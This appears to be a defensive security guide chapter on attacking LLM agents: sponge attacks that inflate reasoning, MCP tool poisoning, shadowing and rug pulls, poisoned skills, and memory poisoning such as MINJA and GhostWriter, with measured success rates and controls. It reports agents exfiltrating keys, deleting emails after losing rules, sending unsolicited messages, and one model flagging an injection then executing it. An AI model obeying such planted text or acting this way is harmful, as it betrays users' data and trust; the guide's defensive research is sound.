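A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Vendors charge for these reasoning tokens but often hide the text from users. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this with a sponge attack that hid a decoy puzzle in material the model would read. The best decoys had many small steps that the model could check, which kept it checking and backtracking. The model then answered the user's question much as usual, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

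| Model or agent | Where the decoy was | Reasoning tokens without decoy | With decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Short passage (SQuAD test) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| o1 | Web article (FreshQA test) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| GPT-5 | Web article | 560 | 3,610 | 6 times |
| Claude 3.7 | Web article | 340 | 1,710 | 5 times |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Skill file | 186 | 795 | 4.3 times |
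| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Skill file | 225 | 622 | 2.8 times |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | Skill file | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 times |

The last three rows are coding agents. A skill file is a set of instructions for one kind of task. The 46-fold increase is so large mainly because o1 normally needed very little reasoning for a short passage. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both of its tests. For coding agents, reasoning tokens understate the extra output, because the agents also wrote files to solve the puzzle. Claude Code's non-reasoning output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545, and its finished programs still passed every test.

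A decoy tuned to the surrounding article pushed GPT-5 to 15,500 reasoning tokens. This adds about 15 cents to a request at the price Kumar and colleagues give, $10 per million tokens. At 10,000 such requests a day, the attack would cost about $1,500 daily and slow the service for everyone else. Newer models were no more resistant. GPT-5 used about two-thirds more reasoning tokens under attack than the older o3-mini, although both needed about 560 without the decoy.

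Three prompt injection filters failed to flag the decoys, which contain nothing obviously harmful. Having another model remove irrelevant text worked against decoys woven into an article, but roughly halved answer accuracy. Paraphrasing the article stopped a generic decoy but lowered accuracy from 60% to 50%. Both defences alter the text the agent needs, so limiting spending is probably the better first measure.

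### Agents that keep replanning

Several agents can exhaust a system without any decoy. In the scenario that ASD's ACSC and its partners used to illustrate system-theoretic analysis, a coordination flaw leads agents to replan and hand unclear tasks to one another. The agencies give no numbers, but if every agent that receives an unclear task splits it between two others, one task becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. Each hand-off adds messages and tool calls, and the total can keep rising even if each agent stays within its own limit.

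The false outputs in that scenario could start with an ordinary outage. An agent that gets no reply from a search tool may produce a plausible answer from the model alone, which the next agent then treats as a search result.

The agencies recommend "graceful degradation", meaning that an agent keeps some functions when others fail. In this scenario, it is safer for the system to switch off functions whose inputs are missing. If the case database is down, the housing agent can still acknowledge an email, but it should not describe the state of an application. The advice could do harm if an operator took it to mean that agents should keep answering with whatever information they have. Agents that pass work to one another also need a way to mark a result as incomplete, so that the next agent does not treat it as finished.

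### Controls and their costs

Pinning protects instructions with the least overhead. Chen's pinned rules used about 47 tokens and returned violations to 0% in all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so the rules did not make them refuse too much. The office's full 3,000 tokens of instructions would take up 1.5% of its window, less than half an email. Somebody has to write the rules out, because a harness cannot pin an unstated expectation. Pinning also failed in 17% of episodes when a recent message was disguised as a policy update from the operator, and in 10% when the harness labelled the pinned rules as impossible to override. Genuine updates should therefore come through a separate channel that no email or document can imitate.

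If breaking a rule would do serious harm, the rule should be enforced outside the model. If Yue's agent had used an account without permission to delete emails, it could not have deleted any after losing the instruction. But it also could not have deleted the emails she approved for deletion, unless the harness granted permission for each approved batch. That step takes work to build and makes users wait.

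Starting a new session for each email avoids most overflow, since each session in the earlier example would hold only 11,000 tokens. It is also cheaper if the harness sends the whole history to the model at every step, as many do. With one model call per email, the model would process about 2.5 million tokens for 24 emails in a single session, compared with 264,000 in separate sessions, before any discount for repeated text. The agent can no longer connect one email with another, which matters little for routine enquiries but could matter in a long dispute.

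Budgets for tokens, time and tool calls limit exhaustion whatever its cause. The harness should count usage across the whole task, including any agents the first one starts, and the model should not be able to raise the budgets. A budget set too low cuts off legitimate work, and one set too high lets smaller attacks through. In the OverThink tests, a cap at three times the normal output would have caught the average attack through a skill file on Claude Code, but not the one through program code, which only doubled the output. Kumar and colleagues also suggest using only the user's question to set the amount of reasoning in advance, so that a hostile document cannot influence it.

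Rate limits cap how fast an agent works, while a budget caps the total. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. These limits also apply to what the agent sends. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after a software engineer, Chris Boyd, connected it to his iMessage account. A cap of 20 messages an hour would have given him time to notice, but it would also have delayed any legitimate mailing. Limits on incoming requests can apply to each sender or to the total, the same choice that affected the onboarding score.

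An agent that reaches a limit also needs a safe way to stop. The agencies want it to stop and refer the matter to a person when the situation is uncertain, which requires someone to be available. An attacker who can trigger the limit at will can halt the service. The harness should record each completed step outside the context window so a restarted agent does not send the same letter twice or leave a record half changed.

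### What the failures look like in logs

An agent that loses instructions may produce no error message. The account is valid, the tool works, and the log shows an ordinary email or deletion. The best clue is a change in behavior after context compaction, such as the agent performing an action it refused an hour earlier. Resource exhaustion is easier to detect if the log records resource use as well as results.

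| Failure | Signs in the log | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated or summarised rule | A refused action succeeds after compaction; a new kind of tool call appears | Time of each compaction, the summary, and which rules remain |
| Rule weakened by length | Violations cluster late in long sessions although the rule is present | Window size and position of the rule at each important action |
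| Overthinking | Reasoning tokens or time rise while answers stay the same length | Reasoning and output tokens per request, with the sources read |
| Replanning loop | Hand-offs and similar tool calls increase while few tasks finish | One task number shared by all agents, with a running total |

The agencies warn that agent logs are often huge and repetitive, and they recommend storage-efficient logging. An office that saves space by discarding the assembled context could lose the only proof that a rule was missing. Instead of storing every window in full, it can keep one copy of each version of the rules and record, at every high-impact tool call, which version was in the window. A blank entry can then trigger an alert before the harness carries out the call.

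## Tool poisoning

A model chooses a tool based on text that the tool's maker wrote, without first reading the tool's code or testing it. An attacker who controls that text, the tool's code or its output can change what the agent does, sometimes even if the agent never calls the tool.

### How an agent learns what a tool does

Suppose the housing office wants its agent to check postcodes, and an administrator connects an MCP server that offers a postcode tool. The server's list gives each tool's name, its description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The harness copies the whole list into the context window before the first email arrives.

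*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that MCP puts no limit on the length or content of a tool description. The schema can also contain free text about each input, and the tool's reply can contain anything. Text from every connected server shares one context window, so a sentence in the postcode tool's description can affect how the model uses the office's email tool.

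Tool poisoning is harder to control when an agent discovers tools at run time. A programmer who connects a tool by hand sees its description, which stays the same until someone edits it. An MCP server supplies its descriptions each time the harness connects, and it can add tools while the agent is running. An office might approve a server that offers one harmless tool, and a week later the server might offer five. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a study by Maloyan and Namiot, who ran 847 scenarios on five servers and found MCP connections 23% to 41% more susceptible to attack than other connections.

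### Poisoned descriptions and later changes

*MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, was the first public account of the attack. The company built a server with a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool's description included instructions that users would not normally see. The agent followed them, read a configuration file and a private login key from the user's computer, and passed both to the tool as an extra input.

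Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval box showed a simplified version of the inputs that left out the stolen key. Even a careful user would probably have approved it. An approval step is of little use unless it shows everything the agent is about to send.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected the agent to the same kind of server and to a trusted email server. The adding tool's description now contained a false rule about the email tool. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It is hard to investigate because the poisoned tool never runs, so the log contains only calls to the trusted email tool. The housing agent would resist this version because its harness takes the recipient's address from the case file.

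A server can also pass review with a clean description and change it later, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. Some agents ask for approval only when the user installs a tool, not when its description changes. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes the problem to the protocol, which has no built-in way to lock a description to one version or identify it by a cryptographic fingerprint. An audit therefore covers only the text the server supplied at the time.

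Reviewers can miss hostile text even on that day. *MCPThreatHive* describes instructions in zero-width characters, which a model receives but a screen does not display. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) lists an attack called ShareLock, which divides its instructions among several descriptions. Someone who reads each description separately may find nothing wrong, so a reviewer should read the raw text of all the agent's tools together.

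### Look-alike names, code and replies

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn of tool squatting, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under the name of a legitimate tool, or a similar name. An administrator may then install the wrong package, or the model may pick the wrong tool from two with nearly the same name. Of the 13 MCP defences that *MCP-DPT* (2026) compares, most cover poisoned tool descriptions but only a few cover squatting.

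A tool's code can do harm regardless of its description. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where a malicious one can read files without any help from the model. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that some tools load new software packages while running, which brings in code that nobody has reviewed. The software that connects an agent to a server can also be vulnerable. *MCPSecBench* (2025) demonstrates this with one such program, mcp-remote, in which a known flaw (CVE-2025-6514) let a malicious server run commands on the user's operating system. Even a model that ignores every hostile instruction cannot prevent these attacks, because they do not pass through the model.

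The last point of attack is the tool's reply. The Five Eyes agencies note that tools can send "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to the model, as an email can. A reply can also mislead without containing an instruction. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* mentions Potemkin, an attack that uses tool output to give the agent a false picture of its surroundings. If the postcode tool returned a real but wrong address, an injection filter would have no instruction to detect, and the agent might send a tenancy letter to a stranger.

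### Why models choose persuasive descriptions

The Five Eyes agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by giving a model a question and two tools that did the same thing, editing one tool's description, and counting how often the model used each tool correctly.

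The order of the tools mattered a great deal. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second correctly. The study therefore ran each of its 258 questions twice, once with the tools in each order, so that position could not explain the results.

| Change to one description | GPT-4.1: edited tool, original tool | Qwen2.5-7B: edited tool, original tool |
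|---|---|---|
| Claim that the tool is the most effective and that the model should call it whenever possible | 78.3%, 10.5% | 66.9%, 8.5% |
| Claim that someone actively maintains the tool | 79.7%, 18.6% | 47.7%, 27.1% |
| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 55.2%, 42.2% | 39.0%, 36.8% |
| Several such changes combined | 75.6%, 6.2% | 69.6%, 6.2% |

A tool with one boastful sentence in its description was used more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool, and combining the changes raised this to more than eleven times. In a wider comparison, assertive wording increased tool use in all ten models. The most sensitive was o4-mini, a reasoning model, which used tools with assertive descriptions over 17 times as often as competing tools.

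These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less easily swayed, but the cause remains. Faghih and colleagues point out that a tool's description need not match what the tool does, so a model cannot check the description's claims against the facts. They suggest giving models a record of each tool's past behavior, collected by a trusted third party or by agreement among many agents.

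The bias would be easy to overlook in ordinary testing. GPT-4.1 answered 78.9% of the questions correctly with the boastful description present and 81.0% with two identical descriptions, a difference that would barely show in a test of whether the agent completes its work. Even a company with no malicious intent has a reason to praise its own tool if it charges customers for each call. An attacker with a look-alike tool can use the same boast to make the model much more likely to choose the fake.

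### How often poisoning works

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of poisoned tool descriptions. It used 1,348 attacks written for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each attack, the poisoned tool's description was written to make the model misuse one of the server's legitimate tools, so the attack counted as a success only if the model produced that call.

The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini. Attacks that altered one input of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that used a rule about related actions to trigger a separate harmful call, such as reading a private key before any file operation, succeeded 26.7% of the time. The altered input is probably harder to notice because the agent is still doing the kind of task the user requested.

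Reasoning made some models more vulnerable. The attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 14.0% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more capable models being better at following instructions. Models rarely refused the attacks, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues also put attacks from an older test of indirect injection into tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. They think these attacks failed because they did not specify when the model should act, whereas an effective poisoned description sets a condition and gives a plausible reason. A vendor that tests its tool descriptions with reused email attacks could therefore report a low attack success rate even if its system is vulnerable to attacks written for tool descriptions.

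*MCPTox* recorded the tool calls that models produced but did not execute them. In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested 18 models across 12 frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build a harness. Their tests executed real tools in 45 attack scenarios, and a separate server under their control recorded whether stolen data arrived.

| | *MCPTox* (2025) | Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) |
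|---|---|---|
| Tested | 20 model settings | 18 models in 12 frameworks |
| Lowest evidence for a success | The model produces the harmful call | The agent sends the attacker's call |
| Average success rate | 36.5% | 22.9% |
| Range between models | 5.1% to 72.8% | 0.4% to 49.7% |

The 22.9% success rate includes three outcomes. In 64.9% of the 2,113 successful attacks, the agent sent the attacker's call but nothing reached the attacker's server. In another 23.0% the agent contacted the server, and in the remaining 12.1% a secret arrived. Confirmed theft therefore happened in just under 3% of all attempts. That figure is better for estimating stolen data, while 22.9% better describes how often the models obeyed. Separating the two guards against a problem that *Labels Are Not Endpoints* identifies in MCP security tests, where the label a tester gives a case in advance can partly determine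 the reported outcome.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 8 of 530 attacks and explicitly refused 223 (42%), citing the poisoned description. The attacks differ from those in *MCPTox*, but the rise in refusals from under 3% is too large to come from the choice of attacks alone. Claude Sonnet 5 identified an attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway. A monitor should therefore check the agent's tool calls, since an agent can correctly warn of an attack in its text and still carry it out.

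Attacks succeeded at similar rates, between 23% and 26%, in nine of the twelve frameworks, and the researchers found no deliberate defence against poisoned tools in the code of any of them. Two frameworks had lower rates because of features not intended as defences. The rate was 16.6% for Pydantic AI, which rejects tools with duplicate names, and 4.6% for AG2, which limits how calls run.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, and the vendors rejected all of them. Passing tool descriptions on unaltered can be defended, because every description is meant to influence the model and software cannot reliably tell a hostile one from a helpful one. However, this does not excuse a framework for accepting two tools with the same name, which is easy to check. Whoever is responsible for screening tools, an office that installs a popular framework today should assume that the framework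 will not do it.

It is less clear how many real servers are poisoned. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* cites a scan of 83 randomly chosen servers that flagged about one in twenty for tool poisoning. The sample is small, and a scanner's match does not establish that someone meant harm.

### OpenClaw and its third-party skills

An agent can gain new abilities through skills as well as MCP servers. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file, so a filter that looks for instructions cannot distinguish a bad skill from a good one.

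Singapore's CSA addressed this in a 2026 advisory on OpenClaw, the personal agent from the inbox case. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, CSA lists malicious third-party skills among the risks, along with weak access controls and unpatched flaws, and warns that these could let an attacker hijack the agent or misuse its tools. The advisory draws on a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wants organisations to grant OpenClaw wider powers only by deliberate decision, never through overlooked defaults.

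CSA advises individuals to install skills only from trusted sources, run the agent under an account with few permissions, and keep sensitive data out of its reach. Organisations should also route the agent's requests through a proxy that enforces policy, test beforehand that the agent refuses what it should, and restore it from a known-good copy after a compromise. Restoring a copy is safer than deleting the bad skill because the skill may already have changed other files or settings.

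The advice about trusted sources is necessary but incomplete, because a trusted author can lose control of an account and an update can change a skill that was safe when it was installed. The limits on permissions and data still help in both cases.

### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In the Five Eyes procurement scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the procurement agent's broad access to approve payments. The organisation granted that access to avoid delays and checked the permissions only once, when the agent went live. Other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's output.

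The tool could be a currency converter, though the agencies do not specify one. The converter has no permission to approve payments, and a review of it alone would rightly rate it harmless. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. These trigger no alerts, and the audit log records ordinary actions by a trusted agent.

The agent here is a confused deputy, like the patching agent that deleted firewall logs. In April 2025, Willison saw the same pattern in Invariant Labs' findings and argued that models are prone to it because they trust any sufficiently convincing text.

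The agencies write that the attacker "inherits" the agent's privileges, which could happen in two ways. If the converter runs with the agent's access token, the attacker can take the token and approve payments without involving the model. Giving each tool its own credential prevents this. If the converter can only return text, the attacker has to get the model to call the payment tool. Separate credentials don't stop that attack, because the agent is authorized to call the payment tool and does so with a valid credential.

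The agencies recommend checking authorisation at each request rather than once at the start. Repeating the check doesn't help if it only confirms that the procurement agent may approve payments, because the agent always has that permission. The software should compare each payment with a purchase order and a supplier's bank details that the agent cannot edit, and reject any mismatch. An attacker would then need to corrupt those records too.

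The agencies also recommend dividing the work into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A reader agent could use the currency converter and other outside tools but have no access to payments. It would pass a few fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount, to an actuator that never receives the converter's text. The amount could still be wrong, so it must still be compared with the purchase order.

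For high-stakes actions, the agencies want several agents to agree and a person to approve. If the agents all run on the same model and use the same converter, one poisoned reply could mislead them all, so their agreement adds less protection than it appears to. The person should see the supplier, account and amount from the original records, to avoid the problem with Cursor's approval box.

### Vetting a tool before the agent can use it

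Official advice on MCP is still limited. The Five Eyes document does not mention the protocol, although its recommendations on third-party components apply to MCP servers. Shaikh and Montaruli refer to a separate NSA warning about deploying MCP, and OWASP includes tool poisoning as MCP03 in its list of MCP risks. An organisation can build a workable procedure from the agencies' general advice.

The agencies recommend keeping an allow list of tools and versions and checking it regularly. For each tool, the office should store a hash of the complete description and schema, which is a fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each time the harness connects, it compares the current hash with the stored one and blocks the tool if they differ. Invariant Labs recommends the same measure. The office can also fix the code version of a server that runs on its own machine, but not of a remote server,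 whose owner can replace the code without changing the description.

Pinning a tool to one version conflicts with the agencies' advice to keep components up to date. An office that had pinned the flawed version of mcp-remote would have stayed exposed after a fix was released. Offices that pin versions need to review each update promptly, and those without time to do so should connect fewer tools.

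A registry should record each component's publisher, exact name and source. The harness should block any component that isn't listed, reject duplicate names and prevent the agent from installing tools itself. An administrator should copy the source address from the publisher's own documentation, because a search for the name may lead to someone else who has registered the same name or a similar one.

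The agencies ask for tool descriptions in a consistent format without persuasive language. The office can achieve this most reliably by writing the descriptions itself and having the harness send those to the model in place of the maker's text. For the postcode tool, "Checks whether a UK postcode exists; input: one postcode" is enough. The office should replace the notes in the schema too. This removes hidden instructions as well as persuasive language, but someone has to test that the model still uses the tool properly. Where two approved tools do the same job, the office should drop one, because neutral wording doesn't remove the model's bias towards whichever comes first.

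A scanner takes less work but misses more attacks. The pattern-matching scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some misses were unavoidable because 19 of the scenarios put the attack outside the description field, for example in a reply. Nine false alarms are easy to check by hand, so a scanner is worth running when an organisation has many tools, provided nobody treats a clean result as approval.

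The harness can check the replies that tools return. For example, it can accept only "valid" or "invalid" from the postcode tool and discard anything else. For tools that must return free text, such as a web search, the office has to rely on the measures against prompt injection. A format check can't catch a false reply that is well formed, so the agencies' advice to confirm critical facts against more than one source also applies to tool replies.

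**Each tool should have separate permissions.** The postcode server doesn't need access to the case database, the mailbox or the office's files, so it should run in an isolated environment that blocks access to them.

| Step | Description | Later change | Look-alike name | Code | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved versions | Closed only if a reviewer reads the raw text | Closed for text and local code; open for remote code | Closed if the list gives the exact source | Unreviewed updates blocked; existing flaws remain | Open |
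| Registry | Open if the publisher is malicious or compromised | Open | Mostly closed | Unknown publishers blocked | Open |
| Neutral descriptions | Closed | Closed for text | Fake loses its persuasive advantage | Open | Open |
| Reply checks | Open | Open | Open | Open | Closed for fixed formats; open for free text and false facts |
| Separate permissions | Open; the model can still misuse other tools | Less damage from changed code | Less damage from a fake tool's code | Less damage | Open; the model can still misuse other tools |

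An attacker can still exploit remote code and free-text replies after all five steps. If a tool has both, the office should treat it as untrusted and keep it out of any run that can reach payments, private records or other people's inboxes. The threat model should name the person who reviews the tool's updates, and record the date of the last review and the hash of the approved text.

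## Memory pollution

Memory pollution, deliberate or accidental, can outlast the email, tool or mistake that caused it. For example, removing a poisoned tool does not delete what the agent has already saved from the tool's replies.

### What an agent stores and when it reads it back

| Kind of memory | Example at the housing office | Harm from a bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| Saved preferences and facts | A resident prefers phone calls | Staff leave a message with a stranger |
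| Logs of past tasks | The steps the agent took to answer an earlier appeal | The agent repeats a wrong step in similar cases |
| Searchable document store | Housing policies and form letters | The agent gives a false rule to everyone who asks |
| Notes shared between agents | An intake agent's note that it has checked someone's identity | A second agent skips the check |

The harness searches the task logs for past tasks that resemble the new one and shows them as examples to the model, which tends to copy their reasoning.

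*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the cycle of reading and writing with two equations. Before session *t*, the memory system compares the new request *x<sub>t</sub>* with the store left by the previous session, *M<sub>t−1</sub>*, and retrieves some entries, *c<sub>t</sub>*:

*c<sub>t</sub>* = ρ(*M<sub>t−1</sub>*, *x<sub>t</sub>*)

After the session, it updates the store from *τ<sub>t</sub>*, the record of everything that happened:

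*M<sub>t</sub>* = U(*M<sub>t−1</sub>*, *τ<sub>t</sub>*)

ρ stands for whatever retrieval method the system uses, and U for any mix of extracting, merging and linking entries. If the housing agent reads a false claim in session 40 and saves it, the claim can reach the model from session 41 onwards. A later record then includes what the agent does with the claim, so the store may gain a second entry that repeats it.

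Retrieval usually ranks memory entries by how similar they are to the request. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of memory defences, points out that this ranking does not measure whether an entry is trustworthy, so a convincing false entry can rank as high as a sound one.

### How far one entry reaches

An injected email affects the session in which the agent reads it, but a polluted memory entry affects later sessions, when the email may no longer be in the mailbox. If the memory store is shared, the entry can also affect people who had nothing to do with the email. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can carry a flawed premise forward indefinitely after the original source has disappeared.

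Suppose the housing agent runs 2,000 sessions a month and retrieves a certain entry in 5% of them, or 100 sessions. If staff review the store every three months, an entry written just after one review appears in 300 sessions before the next. An entry written at a random time between reviews appears in 150 on average.

The agent may also have repeated the false claim in new entries. If it saves one such entry in every ten of those 300 sessions, the store holds 30 more bad entries by the time of the review, and deleting the original does not remove them.

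More frequent reviews would help, but somebody has to read the notes. An agent that saves one note per session produces 6,000 in three months, which take nearly 17 hours to read at ten seconds each. If it saves a note in only one session in 20, the review takes 50 minutes. Saving fewer notes is probably the easiest way to make a review realistic.

### Pollution without an attacker

An agent can pollute its own memory. Suppose the model is asked about an application while the case database is down, and it makes a plausible guess that the resident is in the second priority band. If the harness saves the guess as a fact, next month's session will retrieve it with no sign that it was a guess.

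Lapsed rules are harder to spot because they used to be correct. If the income limit for a housing scheme changes on 1 April, a note from March with the old limit still matches questions about income. Ranking by similarity doesn't account for which figure is newer, so the agent may retrieve both.

An attacker can sometimes exploit the agent's own conclusions without writing any false text. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that watches for harmful behaviour and saves a protective rule after each real attack. The attacker carries out a real attack so that the defence learns a bad rule. The rule still blocks the original attack, but it also causes a lasting loss of service. At the housing office, for example, one malicious file could lead the defence to save a rule rejecting every email with an attachment, which would stop residents from sending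 proof of income. Protective rules therefore need the same review as any other memory entry.

### Planting entries through ordinary queries

Early research on memory poisoning assumed that the attacker could edit the agent's memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could poison the memory by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, relies on a memory shared by all users.

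In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up the second patient's data instead. The agent follows this explanation in its reasoning, and the harness saves the question and the reasoning as a past task. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation, while the agent copies the reasoning from the saved entries. Eventually the store holds an ordinary-looking question paired with the wrong reasoning. When a clinician asks something similar, the harness retrieves that entry as an example for the agent to follow.

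Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, and 76.8% of the victims' later queries did too. Performance on unrelated tasks fell by 10 percentage points for the question-answering agent but by less than 2 for the medical and shopping agents, where a routine quality check would probably have missed the attack.

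*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) retested the medical attack under conditions closer to a working system. The memory store was empty in the first test, but in the second it already held six sound entries, two of them about the victim.

| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per query | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
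|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six sound entries | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six sound entries | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six sound entries | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

The last two rows also used four planting queries instead of two, but that change alone made no significant difference when three entries were retrieved. The drop from 62% to under 7% is large, but the experiment used only one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false explanation. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in hospital systems with millions of records.

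However, the total number of entries in memory matters less than how many resemble the victim's query. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the other, and it barely changed for the shopping agent. They suggest that queries in the first set are short and similar, so harmless entries more easily crowd out the malicious ones. A resident who has just applied for housing has no harmless entries yet, and entries about other people would give them little protection.

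In the Llama results, almost all the poisoned entries went into the store, but the attack never changed an answer when the agent retrieved three entries. When it retrieved ten, the success rate rose to 27%. An office that tests its agent, finds no harm and later increases the number of entries retrieved could cause the agent to use poisoned entries already in the store, so a change to that setting calls for a new test.

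### Emails, tool replies and web links

MINJA's attacker must be a user of the agent, which rules out most strangers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter that removes this condition. The attacker only needs to send emails to someone whose personal assistant reads the inbox. In the main example, the attacker emails a false notice that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant saves it. When the user later asks the assistant to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

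Across five agent designs and four models, the assistant stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and the content later took effect about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any security policy for deciding what to save, since current agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction. The attack also fits the housing office better than MINJA does, because anyone can email the office.

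Fixing the recipient, as the housing agent does, would also prevent the address swap. This suggests that whenever an official record of a recipient, bank detail or permission exists, the software should check that record each time instead of relying on a remembered copy.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that answered 91% to 97% of questions correctly with a clean memory. Poisoned memory shifted between 55% and 67% of answers towards the attacker's target. In these tests, entries from tool replies or other agents did more damage than entries from user input, so notes shared between agents warrant at least as much suspicion as email from an unknown sender.

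The best evidence of memory pollution outside the laboratory comes from marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported on links hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts like this from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software makes these buttons easy to add to a website.

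Microsoft did not count how many memories these attempts changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. But the motive is ordinary competition for customers, so the practice is likely to last. A chief financial officer who clicked a button weeks ago could get a biased comparison of suppliers and see no sign of the cause.

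Microsoft supplies queries that security teams can use to search mail and web logs for AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows that someone received or clicked a link, so the next step is to check that person's saved memories. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is weak evidence because a polluted memory would also influence the explanation.

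### Checks when the agent writes, reads and acts

CSA recommends five controls for memory: validation before writing, isolation by session, access control, snapshots and rollback. The first three make pollution less likely or less widespread, and the other two help an organisation recover.

**Validation before writing** is difficult if it means judging whether a statement is true. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that filters for prompt injection miss many poisoned entries because the text need not contain a command to remember anything. An agent can save it because it looks like a valid fact or a network policy. Dong and colleagues found the same problem when they had GPT-4o screen queries for MINJA. A screening prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one set of records, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general prompt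 caught 123 on the same medical records but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

Researchers disagree about where to place the defence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, which tested a single model, places it at the point of writing, with precise policies on what the agent may store. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) assumes that a check at the point of writing cannot recognise a plausible falsehood, so it places the defence at retrieval. It tested ranking entries by similarity plus a bonus for trusted origin. In one condition this ranking was statistically indistinguishable from no defence, and the study concluded that the bonus had no usable setting at the similarity levels it measured.

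A bonus for trusted entries that is large enough to stop the attack can also push out good material, as an invented example shows. If a poisoned entry has a similarity of 0.90 and a sound, trusted entry has 0.80, the bonus must exceed 0.10 to rank the sound entry first. But a bonus of 0.15 would also raise a barely relevant trusted entry from 0.70 to 0.85, above a useful, harmless note from an email at 0.84.

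The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a policy can restrict the type of content saved without having to recognise lies. The housing office could let its agent save only a contact method, a language and a need for large print, each chosen from a fixed list, which software can enforce reliably. A stranger might still get a wrong preference stored, but not a false housing policy or a new email address. If an agent has to keep free text, no check at either point is enough alone, so its actions have to be checked too.

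**Isolation** limits who a bad entry can reach. Isolating every session would abolish long-term memory, so the boundary is usually the user or the case. If a resident contacts the office twice a month and only her own sessions can retrieve notes about her, a bad entry affects six sessions in three months instead of 300. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker can get round isolation by taking over an account, but each stolen account gives access to only one person's memory. The greater drawback is that isolation limits agents that learn from everyone's work, which is why the hospital agent's memory was shared.

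**Access control** limits which people and programs may write, change or delete entries. Only staff should be able to change the policy documents the housing agent searches. An agent that reads outside email should not be allowed to write to notes other agents rely on.

### Recording origin and setting expiry dates

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from. The harness should store each entry's original source, the session, the date, the program or person that wrote it, and any earlier entries the agent had retrieved in that session. The harness has to add these details itself, because a model that reads hostile text could report a false source.

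When a model rewrites text as a memory, it can easily lose track of where the text came from. An email falsely claiming that inspections have been cancelled may become the memory "Inspections are cancelled", with nothing to show that a stranger made the claim. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this with records that keep their origin and a separate check before the agent acts. One simpler defence that the paper compares allows risky text if the memory contains a phrase such as "confirmed by the user". An attacker could put that phrase in the email, so confirmation should be a field that only the harness can set.

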